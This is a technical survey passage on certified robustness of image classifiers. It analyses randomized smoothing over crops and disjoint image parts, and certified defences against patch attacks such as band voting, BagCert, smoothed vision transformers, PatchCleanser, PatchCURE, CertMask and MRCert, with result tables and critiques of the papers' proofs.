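The number of votes stayed at 100,000, so better estimates can't explain why the mean improves with more crops, although Joshi and colleagues credit them for it. Under separate noise, going from 8 to 16 crops should lengthen the mean's radius by 41%. For max aggregation, the variance of the midpoint falls by only about a quarter, so the radius should grow by roughly 15%.

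The ImageNet results with the DDN network at σ = 1.0 are close to both predictions. Mean aggregation certified 46% of images at radius 1.5 with eight crops and at about 2.1 with sixteen, a 42% larger radius. Max aggregation certified 39% at radius 1.5 with eight crops and at about 1.8 with sixteen, a 20% larger radius.

Separate noise on each crop can therefore account for nearly all of the mean's lead, even if the crops themselves don't differ. If the noise were added to the whole picture instead, the gap would probably be much closer to the 0.8 points or less that Yang and colleagues found for trained networks. The mean would still be the safer choice, because one confidently wrong crop can shift it far less than it can shift the maximum.

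## Does dividing the image into non-overlapping parts avoid the problem?

With k overlapping crops, a changed pixel can appear in several of them, so a radius computed with separate noise on each crop may need to be divided by up to √k. If the parts don't overlap, each pixel appears in only one, and the radius doesn't need this correction. However, each part then contains less of the image.

### How disjoint parts share a perturbation

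Divide a picture into k parts with no pixel in common, and write δ₁, …, δₖ for the pieces of a perturbation δ that fall into them. Their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole:

‖δ‖² = ‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₖ‖².

An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.0 can put all of it into one part or 0.5 into each of four parts. If four crops all contain the changed pixels, the same budget would put 1.0 into every crop.

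Gaussian noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so drawing it separately for each part gives the same distribution as drawing it once for the whole image. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues therefore applies whether a program adds the noise before or after dividing the image. If the program scores every part, averages the scores and counts the result as one vote, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p) without any correction.

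Disjoint parts also have perfectly diverse gradients. Each part's margin depends on different pixels, so the gradients are always at right angles when mapped back to the full image. For the same reason, using separate noise for each part doesn't inflate the radius, but the parts can still make the same mistakes.

### Two halves from the diagonals of each block

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, divide the picture so that both halves still show the whole scene. From every block of 2 × 2 pixels, one half takes the two pixels on one diagonal and the other half takes the remaining two, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so each half keeps most of the visible content. (Sun and colleagues' method of the same name, which selects a noise level for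 each picture, is unrelated.)

The procedure for one picture is:

1. Split the picture into its two halves.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each half, then enlarge it by interpolation to the size the network expects.
3. Classify 100 noisy copies of each half. The class with the most votes over both halves is the candidate.
4. Classify 100,000 fresh copies of each half, and compute a lower bound on the candidate's share of the votes in each, p₁ and p₂.
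5. If p₁ + p₂ is at least 1, return the candidate and a radius. Otherwise abstain.

Enlarging comes after the noise, so the radius needs no correction for it.

The method uses two networks, one for each half, although the theorem would allow a single network for both. Xia and colleagues start both networks from the same pre-trained network and fine-tune them for 40 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. This takes less computation than training two networks from scratch, but it does not reuse one network unchanged.

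### The certificate

Let a = Φ⁻¹(p₁) and b = Φ⁻¹(p₂), and suppose that the attacker puts a perturbation of length r₁ into the first half and r₂ into the second. The candidate's shares can then fall to Φ(a − r₁/σ) and Φ(b − r₂/σ) at worst. The shares of all classes over both halves add up to 2, so the candidate is certain to win while its own two shares add up to more than 1. This holds as long as r₁ + r₂ is less than σ(a + b). For a total length r, the sum r₁ + r₂ is largest when the attacker divides the perturbation equally, in which case it is √2 × r. The certified radius is therefore

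R = σ(a + b) / √2.

With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.95 and 0.80, R is 0.88. If the two views overlapped completely, the attacker could use the full length r on both, and the radius would be σ(a + b)/2, or 0.62. The radius is √2 times as large when the attacker has to split the budget between the two views.

When the candidate gets the same share p of the votes on both halves, the radius is √2 × σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 41% more than standard smoothing certifies for that share. But the candidate usually gets a smaller share on a half than on the whole picture. For example, suppose a linear classifier relies equally on both halves, and a picture is 0.5 from its boundary, with σ = 0.5. The correct class gets 84% of the votes on the whole picture, and standard smoothing certifies the exact distance of 0.5. Each half has half the margin but noise of 1/√2 the size, so the correct class gets only 76% of the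 votes there, and the formula again gives 0.5, no improvement over standard smoothing. Splitting helps when the picture is redundant enough for a network to recognise the object almost as reliably from half the pixels. If the candidate's share is 90% on the whole picture, it must be more than about 82% on each half to certify a larger radius.

Xia and colleagues allow an error probability of 0.001 for each half, so the chance that at least one bound fails can be up to 0.002. They should instead split the permitted error equally between the halves, as Sun and colleagues do for their two certificates. With 100,000 votes, this would hardly reduce the radii.

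The formula doesn't extend to more parts in the obvious way, and Xia and colleagues leave that case open because dividing the budget equally is no longer always the attacker's best choice. Suppose that three parts each give the correct class 99.99% of the votes. An attack that perturbs all three equally needs a length of 6.44σ to bring the average share down to one half. An attack that perturbs only two of them needs 6.21σ, so a formula that assumed equal division would overstate the radius.

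### The argument about image dimension

Xia and colleagues present the method as a remedy for the "curse of dimensionality". They start from an earlier result that the radius smoothing can certify for an image of d numbers is at most 5/√d times the length that the noise vector stays below with probability roughly p. They then derive a limit for two parts with m and n numbers, and conclude that it falls in proportion to 1/√m + 1/√n instead of 1/√d.

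For equal halves, m = n = d/2, and 1/√m + 1/√n equals 2√2/√d. This is larger than 1/√d but falls at the same rate, since doubling d divides both by √2. The noise in each half is also shorter than the noise on the whole picture by a factor of √2. With this included, the limit for halves is √2 times the limit for the whole picture at every d, which is the same factor that came from budget sharing.

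The limit also depends on the noise level σ. Gaussian noise on d numbers has a length of about σ√d, which cancels the √d in the limit and leaves about 5σ, so the limit falls as d grows only if σ falls too. Xia and colleagues set σ = 1/√d in their graph of the effect, but their experiments use the same noise levels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. By contrast, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* estimates the classifier's vote shares under a second noise distribution as well, and claims that this gives a radius that grows in proportion to √d, under assumptions about the classifier.

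### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The experiments used 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet110 networks and 500 ImageNet images with ResNet50 networks. The table gives the best certified accuracy over the noise levels tested, which were 0.25 and 0.5 for standard smoothing, and also 0.18 and 0.36 for the halves.

| Dataset and training | Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
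| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | Standard | 76.2% | 42.4% | 22.2% | 9.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | Two halves | 83.4% | 50.2% | 24.7% | 12.9% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | Standard | 75.5% | 57.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | Two halves | 77.8% | 59.2% | 38.6% | 26.7% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion denoiser | Standard | 83.3% | 57.8% | 31.8% | 18.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion denoiser | Two halves | 86.7% | 67.9% | 42.4% | 29.8% | 21.1% |
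| ImageNet, Gaussian | Standard | 67.0% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% | 0% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian | Two halves | 70.6% | 52.0% | 38.4% | 29.8% | 21.0% |
| ImageNet, Consistency | Standard | 64.8% | 54.0% | 42.2% | 35.0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, Consistency | Two halves | 69.2% | 58.4% | 44.1% | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet, diffusion denoiser | Standard | 66.8% | 46.2% | 31.2% | 24.4% | 0% |
| ImageNet, diffusion denoiser | Two halves | 68.2% | 53.4% | 41.0% | 32.0% | 24.4% |

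The halves do better throughout, but their lead in the last column is exaggerated. With 100,000 votes and σ = 0.5, standard smoothing cannot certify any radius above 1.91, while the formula for halves allows up to about 2.7. Yang and colleagues tested a single Gaussian-trained network with more noise, and it certified 19.6% of ImageNet images at radius 2.0, close to the 21.0% for the halves.

The extra noise levels explain part of the lead at radius 0. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian training, the halves scored 83.4% at σ = 0.18 and 78.1% at σ = 0.25, where standard smoothing scored 76.2%. The extra levels explain less of the lead at radius 0.5, where the halves certified 48.7% using only the noise levels used for standard smoothing. Xia and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks at many noise levels from 0.07 to 0.7, and the halves gave a better trade-off between accuracy and ACR over that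 range.

At equal noise, dividing the image into halves raised ACR by 6% to 30% with Gaussian and Consistency training on the two datasets. The increase would have been 41% if each half had been as easy to classify as the whole image. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, ACR rose by 11% with Gaussian training and 9% with Consistency, compared with 21% and 7% for Horváth and colleagues' ensembles of ten. However, accuracy at radius 0 fell from 64.3% to 55.3% with Consistency training, so half the pixels contain too little to recognise under heavy noise.

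Separate training still improved certified accuracy when Xia and colleagues combined two models with the image halves at σ = 0.18, raising it from 50.2% to 54.6% at radius 0.5 with Gaussian training.

### A gap in the diffusion results

In the diffusion experiments, Xia and colleagues rejoin the two noisy halves before denoising, because the denoiser works better on a whole image. They argue that a perturbation aimed at the classifier has little influence on the denoiser. But the certificate requires each half's votes to depend on that half alone. After joint denoising, a change to one half can affect the votes for both, and the certificate can't rest on the assumption that this effect is small.

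The ordinary theorem still limits how fast each share falls, but the limit must now use the full perturbation length for both halves. The valid radius is σ(a + b)/2, which is the claimed radius divided by √2. The following comparison interpolates between the published CIFAR-10 values.

| Radius | Standard | Two halves, as reported | Two halves, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 72.1% | 77.6% | about 74% |
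| 0.50 | 57.8% | 67.9% | about 59% |
| 0.75 | 44.3% | 56.7% | about 41% |
| 1.00 | 31.8% | 42.4% | about 32% |

The correction almost eliminates the largest gains in the paper. The results with Gaussian and Consistency training don't have this problem, so they are better evidence for the method.

### Averaging pixels within groups

Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, use disjoint groups of pixels for a different purpose. They add noise to the whole image, divide it into groups, and replace each pixel with the mean of its group before a single network classifies the result. Each vote uses only one view, so the method does not resemble an ensemble and is closer to putting a simple denoiser in front of the classifier.

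The mean of |S| independent noise values with standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of σ/√|S|. Averaging over a group of 50 pixels therefore reduces a noise standard deviation of 0.5 to about 0.07. If the pixels in the group originally had similar colours, the picture loses little detail and the network can give more confident votes.

For a fixed partition, averaging is part of the base classifier, so the standard radius R is valid. Goli and Farnia prove the slightly stronger result that the prediction is safe from a perturbation δ whenever ‖Aδ‖ is below R, where A is the matrix that performs the averaging. This holds because averaging twice has the same effect as averaging once, so δ matters only through Aδ. If an attacker changes one pixel in a group of four by 0.2, averaging turns this into a change of 0.05 in all four, which reduces its length from 0.2 to 0.1. But changing all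 four pixels by 0.1 also gives a perturbation of length 0.2, and averaging leaves that perturbation unchanged. The worst-case radius therefore grows only if the network's votes become more consistent.

Goli and Farnia form the groups with superpixel algorithms, which cluster neighbouring pixels of similar colour. They tested three such algorithms with pre-trained ResNet-18 networks on only ten ImageNet classes.

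| Dataset | Standard smoothing | With superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten classes | 58.5% | 64.3% to 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.1% | 51.9% to 55.0% |
| MNIST | 79.6% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.2% | 80.0% to 83.2% |

These are certified accuracies, but the paper gives neither the radius nor the noise level for this comparison. It also doesn't say whether the pre-trained networks were trained to handle noise. If they weren't, standard smoothing would do poorly and any denoising would help a lot, so the gains may be much smaller for a network trained on noisy pictures. The method helped more as the noise increased, but only up to a certain level. With too few groups, it erased the content of the picture, and with very many, it became the same as standard smoothing.

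### When the groups depend on the picture

Superpixels depend on the image's content, so an attacker who changes pixels may also be able to change how they are grouped. Whether this affects the certificate depends on whether the superpixels are computed from the original image or the attacked one.

If the program computes new groups from every noisy copy, the whole routine is still a function of the noisy picture, so the standard theorem covers it however erratically the groups change. Goli and Farnia describe partitioning "the noisy pixels", which suggests that they did this. If so, their radii need no further condition. Grouping this way leaves more noise than σ/√|S|, because an algorithm that groups similar noisy pixels tends to put pixels with similar noise together. The extra noise lowers p, but R is still valid.

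If the program instead computes the groups once from the clean picture and uses them for all the noisy copies, the noise reduction is exact, but a perturbed picture may get different groups and so a different base classifier. Goli and Farnia's second theorem covers groups that depend on the image, but requires that the averaging matrix change by at most ρ times the change in the picture. A superpixel algorithm that assigns each pixel to exactly one group can satisfy this only if it returns the same groups for every picture. Otherwise, as one picture is gradually changed into another with different groups, some pixel must switch groups, and at that point an arbitrarily small change in the picture changes the matrix by a fixed amount.

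The proof doesn't support the stated result either. The theorem multiplies the radius by 1 − ρ, but the proof in the appendix divides it by 1 + 3ρ, which gives a smaller radius for any ρ below two-thirds. The proof also assumes that the image, as a vector, has a Euclidean length of at most 1, but a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image with values between 0 and 1 has a length of about 28.

Sun and colleagues' theorem on noise levels suggests a sound alternative for groups computed from the clean picture. One could certify a radius within which the groups stay the same, then report the smaller of that radius and the one certified for the prediction. With hundreds of groups, a tiny change would probably move some pixel near a border into another group, so the first radius would be close to zero. Goli's follow-up, *Soft Super-Pixel Partitioning for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, introduces soft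 superpixels to stabilise the pixels at the borders. Gradual membership could satisfy a limit on how fast the matrix changes, but the original proof relies on averaging twice giving the same result as averaging once, which may no longer hold. Computing the groups from the noisy picture avoids both difficulties.

### Disjoint parts and overlapping crops compared

| | Overlapping crops (Smooth-Reduce on CIFAR-10) | Two diagonal halves | Pixel groups |
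|---|---|---|---|
| Content of one view | 79% of the enlarged picture, in full detail | Half the pixels, from the whole scene | One mean colour per group |
| Independence | Separate noise is independent, but one perturbation enters many crops | Noise and perturbation both divide between the halves | Only one view |
| Networks | One, without retraining | Two, fine-tuned from one | One pre-trained network |
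| Valid radius | R with noise on the picture; R divided by up to about 5.6 with separate noise on 25 crops | σ(a + b)/√2, if each network receives only its own half | R, if the groups are fixed or come from the noisy picture |

Newer work has done little to test either method. Sun and colleagues mention the diagonal halves only in their related-work section, among methods they criticise for using one noise level for all images.

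Dividing the image into disjoint parts removes the error in the certificate. Adding noise to the image before taking overlapping crops also removes it, and requires no new training. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 with Gaussian training, Pérez and colleagues' flips and crops raised the average certified radius (ACR) about as much with one unchanged network as the diagonal halves did with two fine-tuned networks, although the two tests used different architectures.

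## Can votes over crops certify against an attack confined to one region?

Small views of a picture are more useful against a patch attack, in which the attacker may change pixels arbitrarily but only inside one small region. The region is usually modeled as a square of known size at an unknown position, which represents a physical attack such as a sticker on a stop sign. L2 certificates are too small to help here. Changing all 75 values in a 5 × 5 square of a CIFAR-10 picture can produce a perturbation of L2 length 8.7, while randomized smoothing at σ = 0.5 can certify at most 1.91. But the attack doesn't change a crop that misses the square, so the network's answer on that crop stays the same. Counting crops can therefore certify a prediction without any noise.

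### The vote-margin rule

Suppose a network classifies k crops separately and each crop casts one vote. Let Δ be the largest number of crops that the attacked region can overlap, wherever the attacker puts it. The attacker may control those votes but can't influence the others. At worst, the winner loses Δ votes and one rival gains all of them, so the winner's lead shrinks by 2Δ. The prediction is safe if the winner leads every rival by more than 2Δ votes.

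Levine and Feizi (2020) built a defence on this rule in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. Each view is a narrow vertical band of the picture, with the rest blanked out. A band can start at any column and wraps around at the edge, so a picture 32 pixels wide has 32 bands.

If bands are 4 pixels wide and the attacked square is 5 pixels wide, covering columns 10 to 14, the bands that start at columns 7 to 14 overlap it. Then Δ = 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, and a lead of more than 16 votes is enough to certify the prediction. If 25 bands vote for "cat" and 7 for "dog", the lead is 18. The worst attack leaves 17 votes against 15, so the prediction is still "cat". With 24 votes against 8, the attacker can force a tie, and the prediction is certified only if the tie-breaking rule favours "cat".

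A square block of side s can start at any of 1,024 positions, and the attack overlaps the block at (5 + s − 1)² of them. The table below applies the rule to several kinds of view, including the 25 large crops that Smooth-Reduce uses on CIFAR-10.

| View | Share of the picture in one view | Number of views | Δ | Lead must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band, 4 wide | 12.5% | 32 | 8 | 16 |
| Band, 12 wide | 37.5% | 32 | 16 | 32 (impossible) |
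| Block, 4 × 4 | 1.6% | 1,024 | 64 | 128 |
| Block, 11 × 11 | 11.8% | 1,024 | 225 | 450 |
| Block, 19 × 19 | 35.3% | 1,024 | 529 | 1,058 (impossible) |
| Smooth-Reduce crop | 79% | 25 | 25 | 50 (impossible) |

All 25 Smooth-Reduce crops contain the centre of the picture, so an attack there can affect every vote, and counting votes cannot certify even a unanimous prediction. In general, it can certify a prediction only if every possible attack misses more than half of the crops.

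Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping*, apply the same principle to actual crops. They classify randomly placed crops independently, take a majority vote, and derive the certificate from the limited number of pixels an attack can influence. They claim better certified accuracy and speed than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, particularly when the attacked region is changed in realistic ways, such as by rotation or rescaling.

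The rule also limits crop size. When crops lie entirely inside a 32 × 32 picture and every position is equally likely, a central 5 × 5 attack overlaps 46% of the possible 11 × 11 crops but 58% of the 12 × 12 ones, so crops wider than 11 pixels can't certify anything against it. The limit is this low because central pixels appear in more crops than pixels near the edge. Blocks that wrap around the edge avoid this imbalance and can be up to 18 pixels wide.

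### Why an ensemble gets no such certificate

Suppose ten separately trained networks vote on the whole picture. Every network's input includes the attacked region, so Δ is 10 and the lead would have to exceed 20, which is impossible with ten votes. Counting their votes therefore certifies nothing, however different the networks are. A single network voting on 32 narrow bands can provide a certificate because the attacker can't change most of its votes.

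Diversity among the crops can weaken a certificate against an attack confined to one region, because the winning class's lead is largest when all the crops agree on the clean picture. An L2 perturbation, by contrast, can spread over the whole picture and reach every view, so extra views help only if the network responds to them differently.

Levine and Feizi also attacked their CIFAR-10 classifier with small L∞ perturbations of the whole image, which its guarantee does not cover. The classifier was somewhat less accurate under this attack than an undefended network. If voting over bands worked by imitating a diverse ensemble, one would expect it to help here too.

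The shape of the views determines how much of the picture they can show for a given Δ. Levine and Feizi illustrate this with an 8 × 8 picture and a 3 × 3 attack. A view of four pixels chosen at random includes an attacked pixel 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2 × 2 block. A block is also easier to recognise than scattered pixels.

### Every view needs a limited influence

The 2Δ rule requires a limit on how much a single view can contribute. Votes have this limit, and so do scores between 0 and 1, because an attacked view can reduce the winner's lead over a rival by at most 2, from +1 to −1. The sum of the scores therefore obeys the same rule as the votes. The mean is this sum divided by k, so mean aggregation of probabilities can have a certificate too.

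Raw logits have no such limit, so one attacked band with extreme scores can outweigh all the others in the mean.

Max aggregation has this weakness even with probabilities. If the highest score for "cat" is 0.98, the attacker needs only one view that gives "dog" 0.99. Under L2 perturbations, one confidently wrong crop removed most of the certified radius of max aggregation. In a patch attack, we must assume the attacker can produce such a crop at will.

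Levine and Feizi let each band vote for every class whose score exceeds a threshold, so a band may vote for several classes or for none. This avoids a forced guess when the band shows nothing useful. It raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%, because many bands of a handwritten digit are completely black. On CIFAR-10 the gain was less than one point.

### Counting more precisely with BagCert

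*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) obtains all the votes from a single network run. Its method, BagCert, uses a convolutional network in which each output depends on only a small square of the picture, for example 7 × 7 pixels. The network returns a grid of local scores, and a step function turns each score into 0 or 1. On CIFAR-10, a 5 × 5 attack can affect at most (5 + 7 − 1)² = 121 of the grid's 32 × 32 positions.

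They also improve the counting. The 2Δ rule assumes that every vote within the attacker's reach currently goes to the winner. If some of those votes already go to the rival, the attacker has less to gain. BagCert therefore checks each possible location of the attack separately:

1. Remove the votes that an attack at this location could change.
2. Compute the winner's lead over each rival among the remaining votes.
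3. Check that this lead is greater than the number of votes removed, since all of those could go to the rival.

If the check succeeds at every location, the prediction is certified. In the earlier example of 32 bands, with 23 votes for "cat" and 9 for "dog", the lead of 14 is too small for the simple rule. But if the nine votes for "dog" are spread evenly over the picture, any eight neighbouring bands include at least two of them. Removing those eight bands leaves "cat" with a lead of at least 10, which is more than 8, so the prediction is certified. This check typically raised certified accuracy by about three percentage points without changing the network.

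Against a 5 × 5 patch attack on CIFAR-10, BagCert reached 60% certified and 86% clean accuracy, compared with 57.6% and 83.8% for Levine and Feizi's method with bands. BagCert certified all 10,000 test images in 43 seconds, while the older method took 28 seconds with bands and 788 with blocks.

Bands are much weaker against wide, short attacks, which this comparison leaves out. Metzen and Yatsura also tested 24-pixel attacks of other shapes. An attack 24 pixels wide and one pixel high overlaps 27 of the 32 bands, so no lead is large enough to certify a prediction. One that is 12 pixels wide and two pixels high overlaps 15, so the lead must exceed 30. The certified accuracy of bands was close to zero in both cases, while BagCert's was at least 40% for every shape tested. An attacker has no reason to prefer squares, so high certified accuracy against them covers only part of the threat.

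Certified accuracy can also understate robustness because the worst case is hard to achieve. When Metzen and Yatsura attacked their own network, they could usually change local votes near the middle of the affected area, but this was much harder near its edge, where only a small part of the attacked square is visible.

### Larger views with vision transformers

Smaller views reduce Δ but are harder to classify. On ImageNet, the usual test attack is a 32 × 32 square in a 224 × 224 picture, about 2% of the pixels. BagCert's views are 17 × 17 pixels, and the attack affects at most 144 of 3,136 local votes, so a lead of just over 9% of the votes is enough for a certificate. But a piece of a photograph that small is often unrecognisable, and BagCert certified only 22.9% of the pictures.

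Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, kept Levine and Feizi's bands and rule but replaced the network with a vision transformer, which divides a picture into small squares, called tokens, and relates them to one another at every layer. When most of the picture is blank, the transformer can save computation by leaving out the blank tokens, while a convolutional network has to process the blank area too.

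| Network | Width of band | Lead needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 45% of the votes | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 19 | 45% | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 19 | 45% | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ViT-B | 37 | 61% | 73.2% | 38.2% |

The first three rows have the same Δ, so the 20-point difference in certified accuracy between the ResNet-50 and ViT-B comes entirely from ViT-B recognizing the bands better. Widening the bands from 19 to 37 pixels increased Δ from 50 to 68, but certified accuracy stayed almost the same because the transformer classified more of the wider bands correctly. Clean accuracy rose by four points.

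On CIFAR-10, ViT-B with bands 4 pixels wide reached 67.6% certified and 90.8% clean accuracy. Salman and colleagues label the attack 4 × 4, but the results they list beside it for earlier methods are the ones other papers report for 5 × 5.

The method needs one run for each of the 224 bands. Using only every tenth band cut the time for 1,024 pictures from 31.5 to 3.2 seconds and lowered certified accuracy from 38.3% to 36.9%.

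### Accuracy, certification and speed

A defense can also cover part of the picture and show the network the rest, instead of using small crops. PatchCleanser, the best-known method of this kind, uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one covers the attacked square, wherever it is.

1. Classify the picture once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the majority and add every possible second mask to its picture.
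3. If a minority answer survives all the second masks, return it. If none does, return the majority answer.

The certificate requires the network to classify the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. The network then gives the right answer whenever one mask covers the attack, wherever the other mask is placed. The method therefore rejects any wrong minority answer, because one of the second masks covers the attack and produces the right answer. Crop voting needs most views to be free of the attack, whereas this method needs only one, so its views can show most of the picture. However, it requires many network runs.

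*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches to reduce that computation. The early layers of its network process small parts of the image separately, such as vertical bands 32 pixels wide, and run only once. The attack can corrupt only the features computed from the parts it overlaps. PatchCURE then applies PatchCleanser's masks to these features instead of the pixels, so only the later layers have to run repeatedly. Moving the division between the two stages towards the end of the network leaves fewer layers to repeat.

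They compared many defences against a 32 × 32 attack on ImageNet.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT-B | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Levine and Feizi's bands | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, bands 37 wide | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| PatchCURE, bands 16 wide, all layers | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
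| PatchCURE, bands 32 wide, all layers | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, bands 32 wide, first half of the layers | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, masks on the pixels | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

PatchCURE certifies about twice as many pictures as BagCert while running at nearly the speed of an undefended network. As with crop voting, narrower bands certify slightly more pictures but reduce clean accuracy. Gaining the last 14 points of certified accuracy takes roughly 90 times as much computation as the fastest versions use.

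The speeds for older methods depend heavily on the implementation. The smoothed transformer is about 240 times as slow as an undefended ViT-B in this comparison, but 62 times as slow in Salman and colleagues' own timings for the same band width. Even at the lower figure, it would be much slower than PatchCURE's fast versions.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Better training has improved the masking methods. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training* (2023) searches for the masks that most degrade the network's predictions and trains on those instead of random masks. This raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3% against a square patch covering 3% of the pixels.

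The highest certified accuracy since then is the 75.5% that Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim in *CertMask* for attacks covering 2% of the image, with 84.5% clean accuracy. In their tests, PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified and 83.9% clean accuracy. CertMask needs only one round of masks, placed so that six of them each cover the attack wherever it is. If the answers disagree and one class appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

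The theorems in the paper prove that the masks cover the attack, but not that this rule returns the right class. The attacker may control the answers on all the masked pictures in which the attack is still visible. If exactly six of those answers are "dog" and all the others are "cat", the rule returns "dog". A certificate has to exclude this for each picture, and covering the attack six times doesn't exclude it. The 75.5% figure therefore lacks a complete proof, and PatchCleanser's figures remain the safer reference.

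Voting still has one advantage over the older masking methods. It can certify a deployed classifier's prediction on a picture that may already contain an attack. If the winner leads by more than 2Δ, every picture that differs from the received one only inside one attacked region must get the same answer. The clean original is one of these pictures, so the user knows that the attack, if there was one, didn't change the prediction.

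Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that PatchCleanser's and PatchCURE's tests can't certify the attacked version of a certifiable picture if the attack has changed the underlying network's answer. Without the true label, these tests require the answer to stay the same under all pairs of masks, but masks that cover the attack change it back. MRCert solves this by using up to four masks and treating clean and attacked pictures differently.

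| Method, 32 × 32 attack on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified, including every attacked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Not possible |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The last column is low for voting because an attack can reduce the lead by 2Δ, and the attacked picture must still have a lead of more than 2Δ. The clean picture therefore needs a lead of more than 4Δ. With 32 bands and a Δ of 8, even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

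A weaker guarantee is that the defense will raise an alarm, rather than recover the right class. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to pictures that the network misclassifies or classifies differently under different masks. Voting can't certify a picture when the predictions for its crops disagree too much, but raising an alarm requires only evidence that something is wrong.
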